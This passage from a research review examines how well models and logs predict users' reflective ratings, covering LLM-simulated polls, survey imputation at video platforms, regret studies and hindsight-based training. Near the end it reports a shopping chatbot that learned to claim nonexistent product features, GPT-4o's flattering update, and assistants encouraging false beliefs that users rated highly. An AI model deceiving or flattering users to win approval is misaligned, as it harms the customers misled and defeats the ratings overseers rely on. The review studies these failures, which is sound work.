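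*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested five language models on data from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters. Each model received the voters' demographic details and answered as those voters before and after reading the briefings. On five questions about the other party's supporters, such as whether they were thinking clearly, the real voters became 0.21 points less hostile on an 11-point scale. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became 0.50 points more hostile. Three other models' simulated voters became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real voters. DeepSeek V3's simulated voters barely changed, so they came closest to the real average.

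Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The answers of both models tested this way became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change in real voters who had deliberated. A language model's answers can evidently shift a lot without any relevant argument. The main comparison is also slightly uneven, because the voters discussed the issues with one another, while the models were only given text.

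Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, reached a similar result with newer models. They built simulated citizens from the survey records of 498 people in a 2017 South Korean poll about two nuclear reactors. The simulations mispredicted both the panel's starting opinions and how those opinions later changed. In separate simulated debates, about half the participants changed sides, but far fewer did when given a one-line reminder of their starting position. With five of the six models, the outcome was nearly the same whether or not participants could see one another's arguments.

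If a team puts Dana's quick rating of 6 into a prompt, the model may predict a slow rating close to 6. Predictions made this way will look accurate for every user who didn't change their mind. Comparing them with the quick ratings, carried forward unchanged, would show whether the model improves on those ratings.

*DEBATE* (2025) recorded the public messages and private opinions of 2,788 Americans in 697 discussion groups. When models simulated group discussions, the simulated participants agreed with one another too readily. Training the models on the real discussions reduced this, but the models still didn't match how people's opinions changed.

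A model that can predict a group's responses may not be able to predict those of its individual members, and two studies from 2026 look at individuals. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used 12 models to simulate 341 people who rated a political statement, saw other people's ratings and could then revise their own. The predicted changes correlated only weakly with the actual changes, and people changed less than the models predicted. But the models were given only each person's demographic details and personality scores, so they also had to predict the first rating. They did this poorly, so the study doesn't show how well they would have predicted the changes if given people's actual first ratings.

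Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, come closest to a direct test. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Participants then read three Reddit comments on each subject and gave their views again. Six language models received each person's real first answer, demographic details, personality scores and the same comments, then predicted the second answer.

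On a five-point scale, the models' average errors ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3. GPT-5 Mini predicted the average person much better than it predicted individuals. Its average prediction was off by 0.01, but its typical error for one person was 0.82, the second worst of the six models.

A baseline that carries each person's first answer forward has an average error equal to the average size of people's changes. In their main results, Pohl and colleagues compare the models with one another but not with this baseline. They report that people kept their first answer much more often than the models predicted, which suggests the baseline would be hard to beat. They have published the data, so this too is easy to check.

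The models also failed to identify which comments had persuaded people. Participants ranked the three comments by how convincing they were, and the correlations between their rankings and the models' were between −0.04 and 0.02. Leaving out the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference to the predictions. However, reading three comments involves fairly little reflection, and a longer procedure might produce larger and more predictable changes.

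*DeliberationBench* (2026) measured how much people's answers changed after they discussed a subject with a language model. On a scale from 0 to 10, the answers moved by an average of 0.94 points for one set of questions and 1.30 for another. Predicting that people would repeat their first answers would score 0.91 and 0.87 on the accuracy measure that Peng and colleagues use. The twins' 0.75 comes from different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show the kind of baseline a model would have to beat when a person's first answer is available.

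Quick ratings of entertainment may be easier to improve on than political opinions, which people have often held for years. A team could test this by collecting quick and reflective ratings from a few hundred users, training a model on some of them, and checking whether it predicts the others' changes better than the fitted line does. The team should also ask a separate group to rate the same videos twice with no reflective procedure. If the variance of the changes is 1 in that group and 3 among those who reflected, roughly two-thirds of the variation in the second group comes from reflection, which is the part the model needs to predict.

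## How well do behavioural logs predict satisfaction and regret?

Those studies asked every participant the same questions twice. A large platform can't do that, so it has to infer most people's answers from their behaviour. Companies have built systems that do this for satisfaction with single videos, and researchers have tried something similar for regret after using social media. In both cases, people answered during the experience or within an hour of it, without a procedure for reflection, so the results show how well logs predict momentary ratings.

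### Filling in the missing answers

Platforms use much the same method as the one for predicting reflective ratings, but they train on momentary ratings instead. They fit a model to the viewings that have a survey answer, use it to predict the missing answers (*imputation*), and add the predictions to the ranking score.

At Google, Xu, Badam and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, applied the idea to a recommender that learns by trial and error. They argue that surveys provide information that engagement data lack. Their recommender uses an "imputation network", which Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe as learning to reconstruct missing survey answers from behaviour. The recommender can then earn a reward for predicted satisfaction on every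 viewing, instead of waiting for a rare survey answer. Li, He and colleagues rebuilt the network at the Chinese video company Kuaishou to compare it with their own system.

An imputed answer contains no information beyond the logs and the answers used in training. Suppose 1,000 people watch the quarrels to the end and ten of them answer a survey, seven saying they are satisfied. If the other 990 look alike in the logs, the model gives each of them a 70% chance of being satisfied. That may be a good estimate of the share of the group who are satisfied, but it can't show which 300 or so people are dissatisfied. Dana and Omar, whose session lengths follow the same pattern, could easily get the same imputed answer.

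The ten who answered may also differ from the 990 who didn't. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, address this with *inverse propensity weighting*, which gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom answer. Write $p_i$ for the estimated chance that someone would answer the survey on viewing $i$, and $A$ for the viewings where somebody did. In its usual form, the method picks the predictions $\hat m_i$ that minimise

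$$\sum_{i \in A} \frac{(m_i - \hat m_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 heavy users, of whom 80% are satisfied and 4% answer, and 1,000 light users, of whom 40% are satisfied and 1% answer. It gets 40 answers from heavy users, 32 of them satisfied, and ten from light users, four of them satisfied. The raw average is 72%, but the true figure is 60%. Counting each heavy user's answer 25 times and each light user's answer 100 times gives

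$$\frac{32 \times 25 + 4 \times 100}{2000} = 60\%.$$

Christakopoulou and colleagues report that predictions improved for groups with low response rates and did not get worse for the others. In live tests, ranking by these predictions also raised user satisfaction.

The correction works only if satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to answer. If unhappy light users tend to ignore the survey, the ten answers from light users might include seven satisfied ones. The group's response rate is still 1%, so the weights don't change, and the estimate rises to 75%, an error that researchers can't detect from the data. The weights also make the estimate less stable, since ten people determine half of it.

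*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that survey results can still be biased when a live test randomly assigns users to two rankings, because answering is optional. Suppose 60% of people are satisfied under both rankings. Under the old one, 20 of the 1,000 people surveyed answer, 12 satisfied and eight dissatisfied. If the new ranking makes some dissatisfied people leave before the survey appears, it might collect 12 satisfied answers and four dissatisfied ones. Satisfaction would then appear to have risen to 75%, even though it is still 60% among all users.

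*SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) combines imputed survey answers with a correction for who responds. The researchers report better results than earlier methods on public and commercial datasets. In a live test on a short-video platform, their system raised both watch time and the ratio of positive to negative feedback. The higher ratio is better evidence of satisfaction, because a feed can raise watch time just by being harder to leave.

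Researchers are also starting to make this kind of prediction outside video. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) pairs logs with explicit satisfaction scores for AI overviews, the machine-written summaries shown with search results. Its data come from a purpose-built user study and from real users of a commercial search engine.

### One answer in 10,000 views

Kuaishou's system, called EASQ, shows how scarce survey answers can be. The company shows its survey on about 0.5% of video views, and people click on fewer than 2% of those surveys:

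$$0.005 \times 0.02 = 0.0001.$$

That is at most one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watches 100 clips a day would answer at most once every 100 days on average.

The question is "Are you satisfied with this video?", with the answers "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain". It appears at the bottom of the player only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, and people can answer with one click while the video runs. Dana could therefore answer "Satisfied" seven seconds into the quarrels, almost a quarter of an hour before she knew how late she would get to bed.

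Li and colleagues want an immediate reaction. They say that their question captures the quality of the user's experience with the current video, unlike surveys about long-term interests or values. They also call the answers a measure of "true user satisfaction", but the answers are momentary ratings.

The team checked whether the survey answers were meaningful by comparing them with behaviour. People watched, liked and otherwise engaged with videos they marked "Satisfied" more than their own average, and with videos they marked "Dissatisfied" less, so they weren't clicking at random. But Dana's reflective ratings would partly fail this test, since she gave the quarrels a 2 after watching them longer than anything else. The more closely survey answers follow behaviour, the less they can add to a prediction based on it. To find out whether they add anything reflective, the team would need to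 ask some of the same people to review the same videos a week later, then check whether the original answers improve a behaviour-based prediction of those reviews.

A model trained on both kinds of data at once would mostly ignore the survey, because behaviour outnumbers it by at least 10,000 to one. EASQ therefore has three parts:

1. The main network learns from behaviour which of two videos a person prefers.
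2. A separate survey network learns to score videos marked "Satisfied" above those marked "Dissatisfied". It builds on the main network's output through a small set of extra parameters called a low-rank adapter. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has only 16,000 numbers to learn instead of a million, which suits a small number of answers. This training can't alter the main network.
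3. A further training signal, adapted from a method for language models called direct preference optimisation, pushes the main network towards the order given in the survey answers.

The system minimises a weighted sum of the three errors,

$$L = L_{\text{behaviour}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{survey}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{alignment}},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the influence of the survey. It updates continuously as new answers arrive. Only the main network's score decides what people see.

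Li and colleagues first tested how well different models ranked videos that people had marked "Satisfied" above those they had marked "Dissatisfied". The table shows how often a satisfying video came first, and the average score when a satisfying video gets 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, 0.33 for third and so on. The two scenarios are different parts of the platform.

| Model | Satisfying video first, scenario 1 | Satisfying video first, scenario 2 | Rank score, scenario 1 | Rank score, scenario 2 |
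|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model with survey labels added | 43.8% | 47.0% | 0.602 | 0.628 |
| Imputation network | 44.6% | 44.9% | 0.602 | 0.617 |
| SAQRec | 46.9% | 48.1% | 0.604 | 0.650 |
| EASQ | 47.7% | 51.1% | 0.629 | 0.668 |

EASQ did best, by a small margin. In the second scenario, the imputation network did slightly worse than the simplest method, despite filling in answers in a more elaborate way. Li and colleagues rebuilt the rival systems themselves and might not have tuned them as well as the original teams would have. They say that adding survey answers improved the behaviour model, but their table leaves out the version trained on behaviour alone. That is the most important comparison here, because it would show how much the survey contributed.

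EASQ then ran for seven days on 5.1% of the platform's main traffic. Watch time rose by 0.56% in one scenario and 0.46% in the other. For someone who watches for an hour a day, that is at most about 20 more seconds. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and "Dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. If these are relative changes, a satisfied share of 70% would have become 70.7% in the first scenario. People also forwarded about 2% more videos.

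A week is too short to tell whether the extra time in the app is a sign of sustained value, as Li and colleagues take it to be. The survey results are more persuasive, but they come from the same question whose answers EASQ was trained to predict, and the extra "Satisfied" answers may partly reflect who chose to click. The test does show that such rare answers can change a large platform's ranking in the intended direction.

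### What people regret

People who regret an evening are comparing it with a better one they could have had. A viewer can rate their satisfaction with a clip without considering what else they could have been doing. Regret is therefore closer to a reflective judgement than satisfaction is, even when people report their regret straight away.

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier studies of how people judge their phone use. In one, Kai Lukoff and colleagues (2018) sampled 86,402 sessions of app use. People's reasons for opening an app, such as a specific purpose or habit, predicted how meaningful or problematic the session felt, but its length did not. Passive browsing of social media felt least meaningful.

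In 2021, Hyunsung Cho and colleagues studied features within apps and found that people rarely regretted messaging or posting, but often regretted scrolling through feeds and recommendations. In most sessions they regretted, people had started with a worthwhile aim and then drifted from it. Longjie Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025, when they used a language model that can read images to analyse more than 34,000 smartphone screenshots. People strayed from their original goal in about 60% of sessions, and regret was highest when they did.

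A platform can easily log whether Dana messaged a friend or scrolled through recommendations, so it can use Cho's finding. Her goal in opening the app is harder to log. If she opens it to learn how to fix a tap and stays for the quarrels, her search for taps is a clue to her goal. But if she means to watch one sketch before bed, the log looks the same as if she had planned to stay all evening.

### Predicting regret before the app opens

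Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict regret before a session began, early enough for an app to intervene. They recruited Android users who spent more than an hour or two a day on social media. The final sample was 21 people aged 18 to 33, mostly undergraduates at one university.

For a week, software on participants' phones logged which apps they opened and when, but not what they saw. An $80 smartwatch recorded heart rate, movement and skin temperature for one minute in every five. When someone left one of 12 social media apps, a notification asked them to rate their regret from 1 to 7 and to say how meaningful the session had been and whether they had spent less or more time than they intended.

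The study collected 1,445 rated sessions. Half were on Instagram, and the median session lasted 1.4 minutes. The average regret rating was 3.46. About 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions by the same person, and 20% was between people. A model therefore has a lot of session-to-session variation to predict, but some of it must come from people rating inconsistently. Nobody rated a session twice, so the noise ceiling is unknown.

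Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people mind losing control of their time more than spending it. Regret correlated at 0.48 with spending more time than intended (the intention gap) and only 0.20 with session length. In a model with both, an increase of one standard deviation in the intention gap was associated with 0.72 points more regret, compared with 0.18 points for session length.

This fits the earlier studies, but the size of the effect is doubtful because people reported their regret and the gap between intended and actual use in the same survey. If someone closes the app annoyed with themselves, that mood may raise both answers. The two questions also overlap in meaning, since saying you spent more time than you intended is close to expressing regret. The researchers could have asked people, as they opened the app, how long they meant to stay, and then compared their answers with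 the logs.

Regret was also about 0.3 points higher at night (95% interval 0.03 to 0.58), after the researchers adjusted for night sessions being longer. It seemed slightly higher when people came straight from a productivity app such as email, but the interval included zero. In interviews, people said they most regretted sessions they had used to put off a task, and that they knew this while scrolling.

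For prediction, Ahmed and colleagues used only information available before the app opened, which excluded every survey answer and therefore the intention gap. The model had to identify sessions that a person rated above their own median for regret, and about a third of sessions qualified. Because the threshold depended on each person's usual answers, one person's 3 could count as regretful while another's 5 might not.

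The researchers tested the model in two ways. In one, they trained it on a random 70% of each person's sessions and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this with 50 different splits. In the other, they trained it on everyone except one person and tested it on that person. The scores are AUCs, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | People | AUC, some of the person's sessions in training | AUC, person left out of training | People with an AUC of at least 0.70 |
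|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 21 | 0.732 | 0.536 | 5 |
| Smartwatch | 19 | 0.701 | 0.565 | 5 |
| Phone and smartwatch | 19 | 0.740 | 0.555 | 5 |

Two people had no usable smartwatch data. Adding the watch to the phone data raised the AUC by 0.008, less than the AUC typically varied between random splits. But the watch data changed which people the model predicted well. One person's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.79, and another's fell from 0.76 to just under 0.70. Even the larger change is uncertain, because that person had 15 test sessions.

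The averages don't fit well with the individual results. In the phone and smartwatch row, five people scored between 0.75 and 0.96 and the other 14 scored below 0.70, so the model didn't work well for most participants. Even if all 14 had scored exactly 0.70, the average across people would be about 0.73, not 0.740. The published average may have given some people more weight than others. Ahmed and colleagues note that pooling everyone's sessions gives higher figures than averaging across people, partly because one person contributed 17% of the sessions, but they say their main results use the average across people.

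The random split is a bigger problem. The combined model relied on four inputs: the previous day's screen time, the previous day's step count, the day of the week and the current day's screen time so far. The first three are the same for every session on a given day, and in a week-long study they nearly identify the date. Random splitting puts some of Tuesday's sessions in the training data and others in the test data, so the model can learn from the training sessions that Tuesday was a bad day and use this to predict the test sessions.

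Suppose Dana has a deadline on Tuesday and regrets seven of her ten sessions, then regrets two of ten on Wednesday. A model that knows only the day would rank every Tuesday session as more regrettable than every Wednesday one. Its AUC would be

$$\frac{7 \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(7 \times 3 + 2 \times 8)}{9 \times 11} \approx 0.75,$$

where the first term counts correctly ordered pairs and the second gives half credit for ties. That is as good as the published result, but the model knows nothing about what makes Dana regret a session. It would be useless on Tuesday morning, before she had rated anything. Training on the first five days and testing on the last two would show how much of the result survives. Ahmed and colleagues mention splits by time when they review earlier work, but these results come from random ones.

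The scores for people left out of training avoid this problem but are barely better than guessing. With an AUC of 0.536, the model ranks a regretful session above another session by the same person about 54 times in 100. The scores varied by about 0.1 from person to person, so the differences between 0.536, 0.555 and 0.565 mean little. Ahmed and colleagues call the phone result a "usable" starting point for new users, but elsewhere they describe it more accurately as barely above chance. They advise collecting a week or two of data from each user, then checking whether the model works for that person before relying on it.

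The regret ratings also all come from within an hour of the session, because the researchers dropped 42 sessions that people rated later. Within that hour, how long people waited made no difference to their ratings. But a model trained on these ratings might still miss sessions that people come to regret the next day.

These results are weak, but they don't rule out predicting regret from logs. The sample was only 21 people, and the researchers deliberately ignored everything that happened during the session. A platform records what each person watched and when they skipped, which may matter more than the previous day's step count. It could also ask people what they came for, which would take a few seconds and capture the intention missing from the logs.

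### Can people predict their own ratings?

People may also know in advance how much they will like something. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *You Know What You Will Like*, using data from MovieLens. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site's home page included questions about individual films, and members who hadn't seen a film could predict their rating of it, from half a star to five stars.

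Chen and colleagues describe a later rating as the sum of four parts:

$$\text{rating} = \text{film's general appeal} + \text{member's generosity} + \text{match} + \text{noise}.$$

A recommender with millions of ratings can estimate the first two parts well. It can also estimate the match between the member and the film, as far as past ratings reveal it. The member may know more about the match, for example if the trailer didn't interest her, or if she loves the director's other films but has never rated them. Neither the recommender nor the member can predict the noise, such as her mood when she watches the film.

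Members made 26,020 guesses, and 551 of these, from 277 people, were followed by a rating at least a day later. Most ratings entered within a day came less than half an hour after the guess, too soon for the member to have watched the film, so these members were probably correcting a mistake. The researchers compared the guesses with MovieLens's own predictions and with models they trained on up to 33 million ratings.

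| Prediction | Correlation with later rating | Pairs of films in the right order | Average error in stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member's own guess | 0.69 | 72% | 0.61 |
| Trained models combined with film and member details | 0.59 | 66% | 0.72 |
| Model based on similar films | 0.56 | 67% | 0.73 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 64% | 0.73 |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 56% | 0.84 |

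A member's guess predicted a film's rating clearly more accurately than any of the models did. Adding the guess to all the other information cut the mean squared error by 26%. Members' stated certainty added little, and their earlier guesses about other films, even similar ones, could not replace a guess about the film itself.

A recommender mainly needs to rank items for one person, and the trained models' advantage over members' own guesses is less certain on that task. Only 77 members had given different ratings to at least two films, and the models' ranking accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the members' guesses. For ratings that members entered at least 90 days after guessing, the models ordered films correctly 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 56% for the guesses.

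The models also did as well as the members' own guesses on films they had plenty of data about. Some members said they hadn't seen a film that they had rated, typically about four years earlier. These 238 films were mostly older and widely rated, and the members were heavy users of the site. Their guesses correlated at 0.67 with their old ratings, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for the models. These cases are still useful for testing the guesses, because a guess can't influence a rating made years before.

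The comparison also includes only the 2.1% of guesses that led to a usable rating. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they expected to give one. Chen and colleagues gave extra weight to rated films that resembled the unrated ones, and the guesses still performed better. But that correction isn't enough if people avoid watching the films they have misjudged.

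MovieLens ratings are also ordinary ratings, not reflective ones. The study therefore shows that people have relevant knowledge that the logs lack, but it doesn't show that they can predict their own reflective ratings.

Still, a member's guess is available when a recommender chooses what to show, while watch time and quick ratings come only afterwards. But members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, and the site needed about 5,500 prompts for each guess it could check. It would make sense to ask only about the few items a system is about to recommend. Among the films that MovieLens ranked in a member's top hundred, the member's guesses put pairs in the right order 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the site's own predictions. Before a compilation of quarrels starts, Dana's app could ask how worthwhile she expects to find it a week later, then compare her answer with her review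 the following week.

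## What changes when systems learn from later judgements?

Once a model can predict how someone will judge an item, a platform can use its predictions to decide what that person sees. The experiments that come closest to this used labels that are easier to collect than the reflective ratings in Dana's app. Participants said what they would ideally read, whether they wanted more tweets like the one on the screen, or how satisfied they were once they knew the outcome. A system that picks the items with the highest predicted ratings also tends to pick items whose ratings it has overestimated, a problem that accuracy figures don't show.

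### Recommending what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues built one recommender for what people want to read and another for what they wish they wanted to read. The training data came from 898 people who looked at 52 social media posts about news articles. They said how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. They also answered two questions on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?"

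The second question measures ideal preference, but people answered it without a delay, reminders or any explanation of "ideally". Their answers are therefore quick judgements about an ideal, not reflective ratings.

The researchers set aside ten articles, chosen for how much people's two answers differed. For each article, they trained one model on the "actually" answers and one on the "ideally" answers. Both were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The inputs were a person's read-now and save-later scores for the other 42 articles, so a new user could get a recommendation without answering a question about ideals.

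The predictions were rough, with an average error of about 25 points. Still, the article a model ranked first was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. Personalisation mattered less for "ideally" scores than for "actually" scores. People gave an average "ideally" score of 68 to the article picked for them and 65 to the article with the highest average, so for these articles, recommending the same one to everyone would have met their ideals nearly as well. The gap was larger for "actually" scores, which averaged 59 and 52.

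In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 posts and were each recommended one of the remaining ten articles. Each person was randomly assigned to receive the article one model predicted they would want most, the article another model predicted they would ideally want most, or an article picked at random from the ten. Both models' picks did better than the random picks on every measure. The two models often picked the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom their picks differed. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

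| Outcome | "Actually" model | "Ideally" model |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
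| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed the "ideally" articles less but felt better off for having read them. They also said they would pay 19% more for the service, though nobody had to pay. In a pilot study, almost half the people had said they would pay nothing.

People had to choose between the recommended article and a random one from the ten; they couldn't choose to read nothing. Of those offered an article meant to match their ideal preferences, 60% chose the random one. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so Khambatta and colleagues could compare the two groups without the results being skewed by who had opted in. The gain in feeling better off didn't depend on whether people had wanted to read the article.

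On a real platform, though, an article that Dana scrolls past does her no good. As a rough check, count only the people who chose the recommended article, and treat the bottom of the "better off" scale as no benefit. The benefit per person is then

$$0.52 \times (3.20 - 1) = 1.14 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.40 \times (3.91 - 1) = 1.16,$$

which is almost the same for both models. This assumes that willing readers benefit as much as everyone else, when they probably benefit more. But it suggests that an "ideally" recommender could lose much of its advantage by recommending articles that people don't open.

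People also reported all these outcomes within minutes of reading a single article. The "ideally" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actually" model was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. Someone who says she would ideally read about finance because it sounds sensible may, for the same reason, say that reading about it left her better off. The training labels and the reported outcomes would then contain the same error. Asking her a month later whether she had used any of the tips would be a better test.

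### Re-ranking Twitter

In their Twitter audit, published in full in 2025, Milli and colleagues tested a feed based on what users say they want. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, users said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, then built a third timeline from the ten highest-scoring of each user's roughly 20 tweets.

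Overall, users rated the tweets chosen by engagement ranking slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 lower. The tweets it chose expressed more anger than those in the newest-first timeline (0.47 standard deviations), were more partisan (0.24) and showed more hostility to the other political side (0.24). They also left readers feeling slightly worse about that side (0.17).

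Tweets in the timeline built from users' answers were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement timeline. Nearly all the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two.

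More careful questions might not remove this side effect. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study in which ranking by stated preferences reduced the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, in which case people may still do it after reflection. A feed can therefore match each user's considered preferences and still show them less from people they disagree with.

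The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side. But it added a goal that users hadn't asked for, and somebody has to decide whether that goal is worth having.

Nobody scrolled through either of these new timelines. The researchers ranked tweets using people's real answers, while a platform would have to predict most answers and would get some wrong. The researchers also had a tiny pool of tweets, about half of them selected by engagement ranking. A platform could search thousands of tweets and might find civil ones from the other side that people would be glad to read. Writers would adapt to a new ranking, which could make the timelines better or worse.

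Platforms have some reason to learn from users' later judgements. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that ranking by predicted survey answers can make users more likely to stay. Survey answers are scarce, but platforms can also learn from "show less" buttons and from tools such as Compass, which let people name what they want to see.

### Showing people how things turned out

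A chatbot can influence its own rating more directly than a feed can, because it can tell the rater what to expect. *RLHS* tests this with a simulated shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot can see each product's full specification, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about it.

The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer had learned something about how the purchase turned out. A larger language model, rather than people, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations was better. Each task used 10,000 of these comparisons.

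The measure of how well the customer really did is

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if she buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks what she needs} \\ \dfrac{\text{cheapest suitable price}}{\text{price she paid}} & \text{if it has what she needs.}\end{cases}$$

If Dana pays $1,000 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $800, she scores 0.8. If the chatbot falsely tells her that an ordinary television is 8K and she buys it, she scores −1, even though she may be delighted when the conversation ends.

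With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while $U$ fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim features the products didn't have. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and $U$ rose together. Simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice produced a similar pattern.

The team then tested the shopping chatbots on 200 people online, half using each version. Participants were told what product they needed, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

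| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit, $U$ | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots, and would have slightly favoured the one that misled its customers. The first ratings were significantly correlated with $U$ for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the other one. Whether a quick rating is informative can therefore depend on what the system has learned to do to get it, so a correlation measured before training may not hold afterwards.

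Hindsight also has an advantage when the outcomes are simulated, because the chatbot can't improve the outcome by making the product sound better, as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation. But the chatbot could still benefit from the simulator's consistent mistakes. If the simulator always assumed that cheap televisions last ten years, training would reward the chatbot for recommending cheap televisions.

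The experiment is also much simpler than most situations in which people seek advice. The researchers gave people a requirement, and one fact showed whether the product met it. The second rating was therefore better informed, but nobody asked the customer to consider whether she needed an 8K television at all. Someone advising Dana on her pension might not learn the outcome for 30 years. *RLHS* acknowledges that advice with long and complicated consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

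### When approval hides the problem

OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o in a product that it said had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win thumbs-up ratings, and its trial with users before launch relied on similar evidence, including thumbs ratings, which of two answers users preferred and how they used the product. The trial was therefore likely to favour a model that had learned to please people, whether or not it helped them.

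None of the checks required for launch measured flattery. OpenAI launched because the users approved, despite its expert testers' doubts.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future launches. It also said it would block a launch over qualitative concerns even when user tests looked good. The second change can work with the existing rating, as long as someone has the authority to overrule it. But it depends on the testers' judgement, and OpenAI says judging a model's behaviour is partly a matter of taste.

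For evidence from many more conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Two of the four researchers were from Anthropic. They used language models to look for three ways in which a conversation might undermine a person's own judgement:

- The assistant encourages false beliefs, for instance by confirming that strangers are persecuting the user.
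- It makes value judgements for the user, such as declaring that a partner is "toxic".
- It takes over personal decisions, for instance by writing messages that the user sends unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, encouraging false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

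Conversations with signs of actual harm, in which people seemed to have acted on the assistant's value judgements or scripts, got far fewer thumbs-ups than average. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude said things like "it wasn't me" and "I regretted it instantly". This fits the idea that people judge advice differently once they know what it led to, but the comparison is partly circular because the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret.

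Conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs got more thumbs-ups than average. Asking these users again a month later might not help, because a later rating can correct an error only if the person has found out about it, and most of them showed no sign of doubting their new beliefs.

These results don't show that people prefer having their judgement undermined. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

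Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a *preference model*, which scores possible answers and supplies a reward in training. Theirs had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups. Picking from larger groups barely changed how often the chosen answers took over the user's judgement. On these artificial prompts, the preference model didn't share the bias in the thumbs ratings, but using it to select answers didn't protect users either.

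### What optimisation does to a prediction

Picking the highest-scoring answer from a group is a simple kind of optimisation, and a few numbers show how it goes wrong. Let $s$ be a model's score for a video and $t$ the value Dana would place on it after reflection, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is $\rho$ and the relationship is a straight line, then

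$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid s] = \rho\, s.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, a video that scores two standard deviations above average is expected to be only one standard deviation better than average for Dana. The rest of its high score is error. If both quantities follow a bell curve, about one in eight videos with that score is worse than average for her.

The gap widens as the system has more videos to choose from. The table shows what to expect from the top-scoring one.

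| Videos to choose from | Score of the top video | True value if $\rho = 0.5$ | True value if $\rho = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
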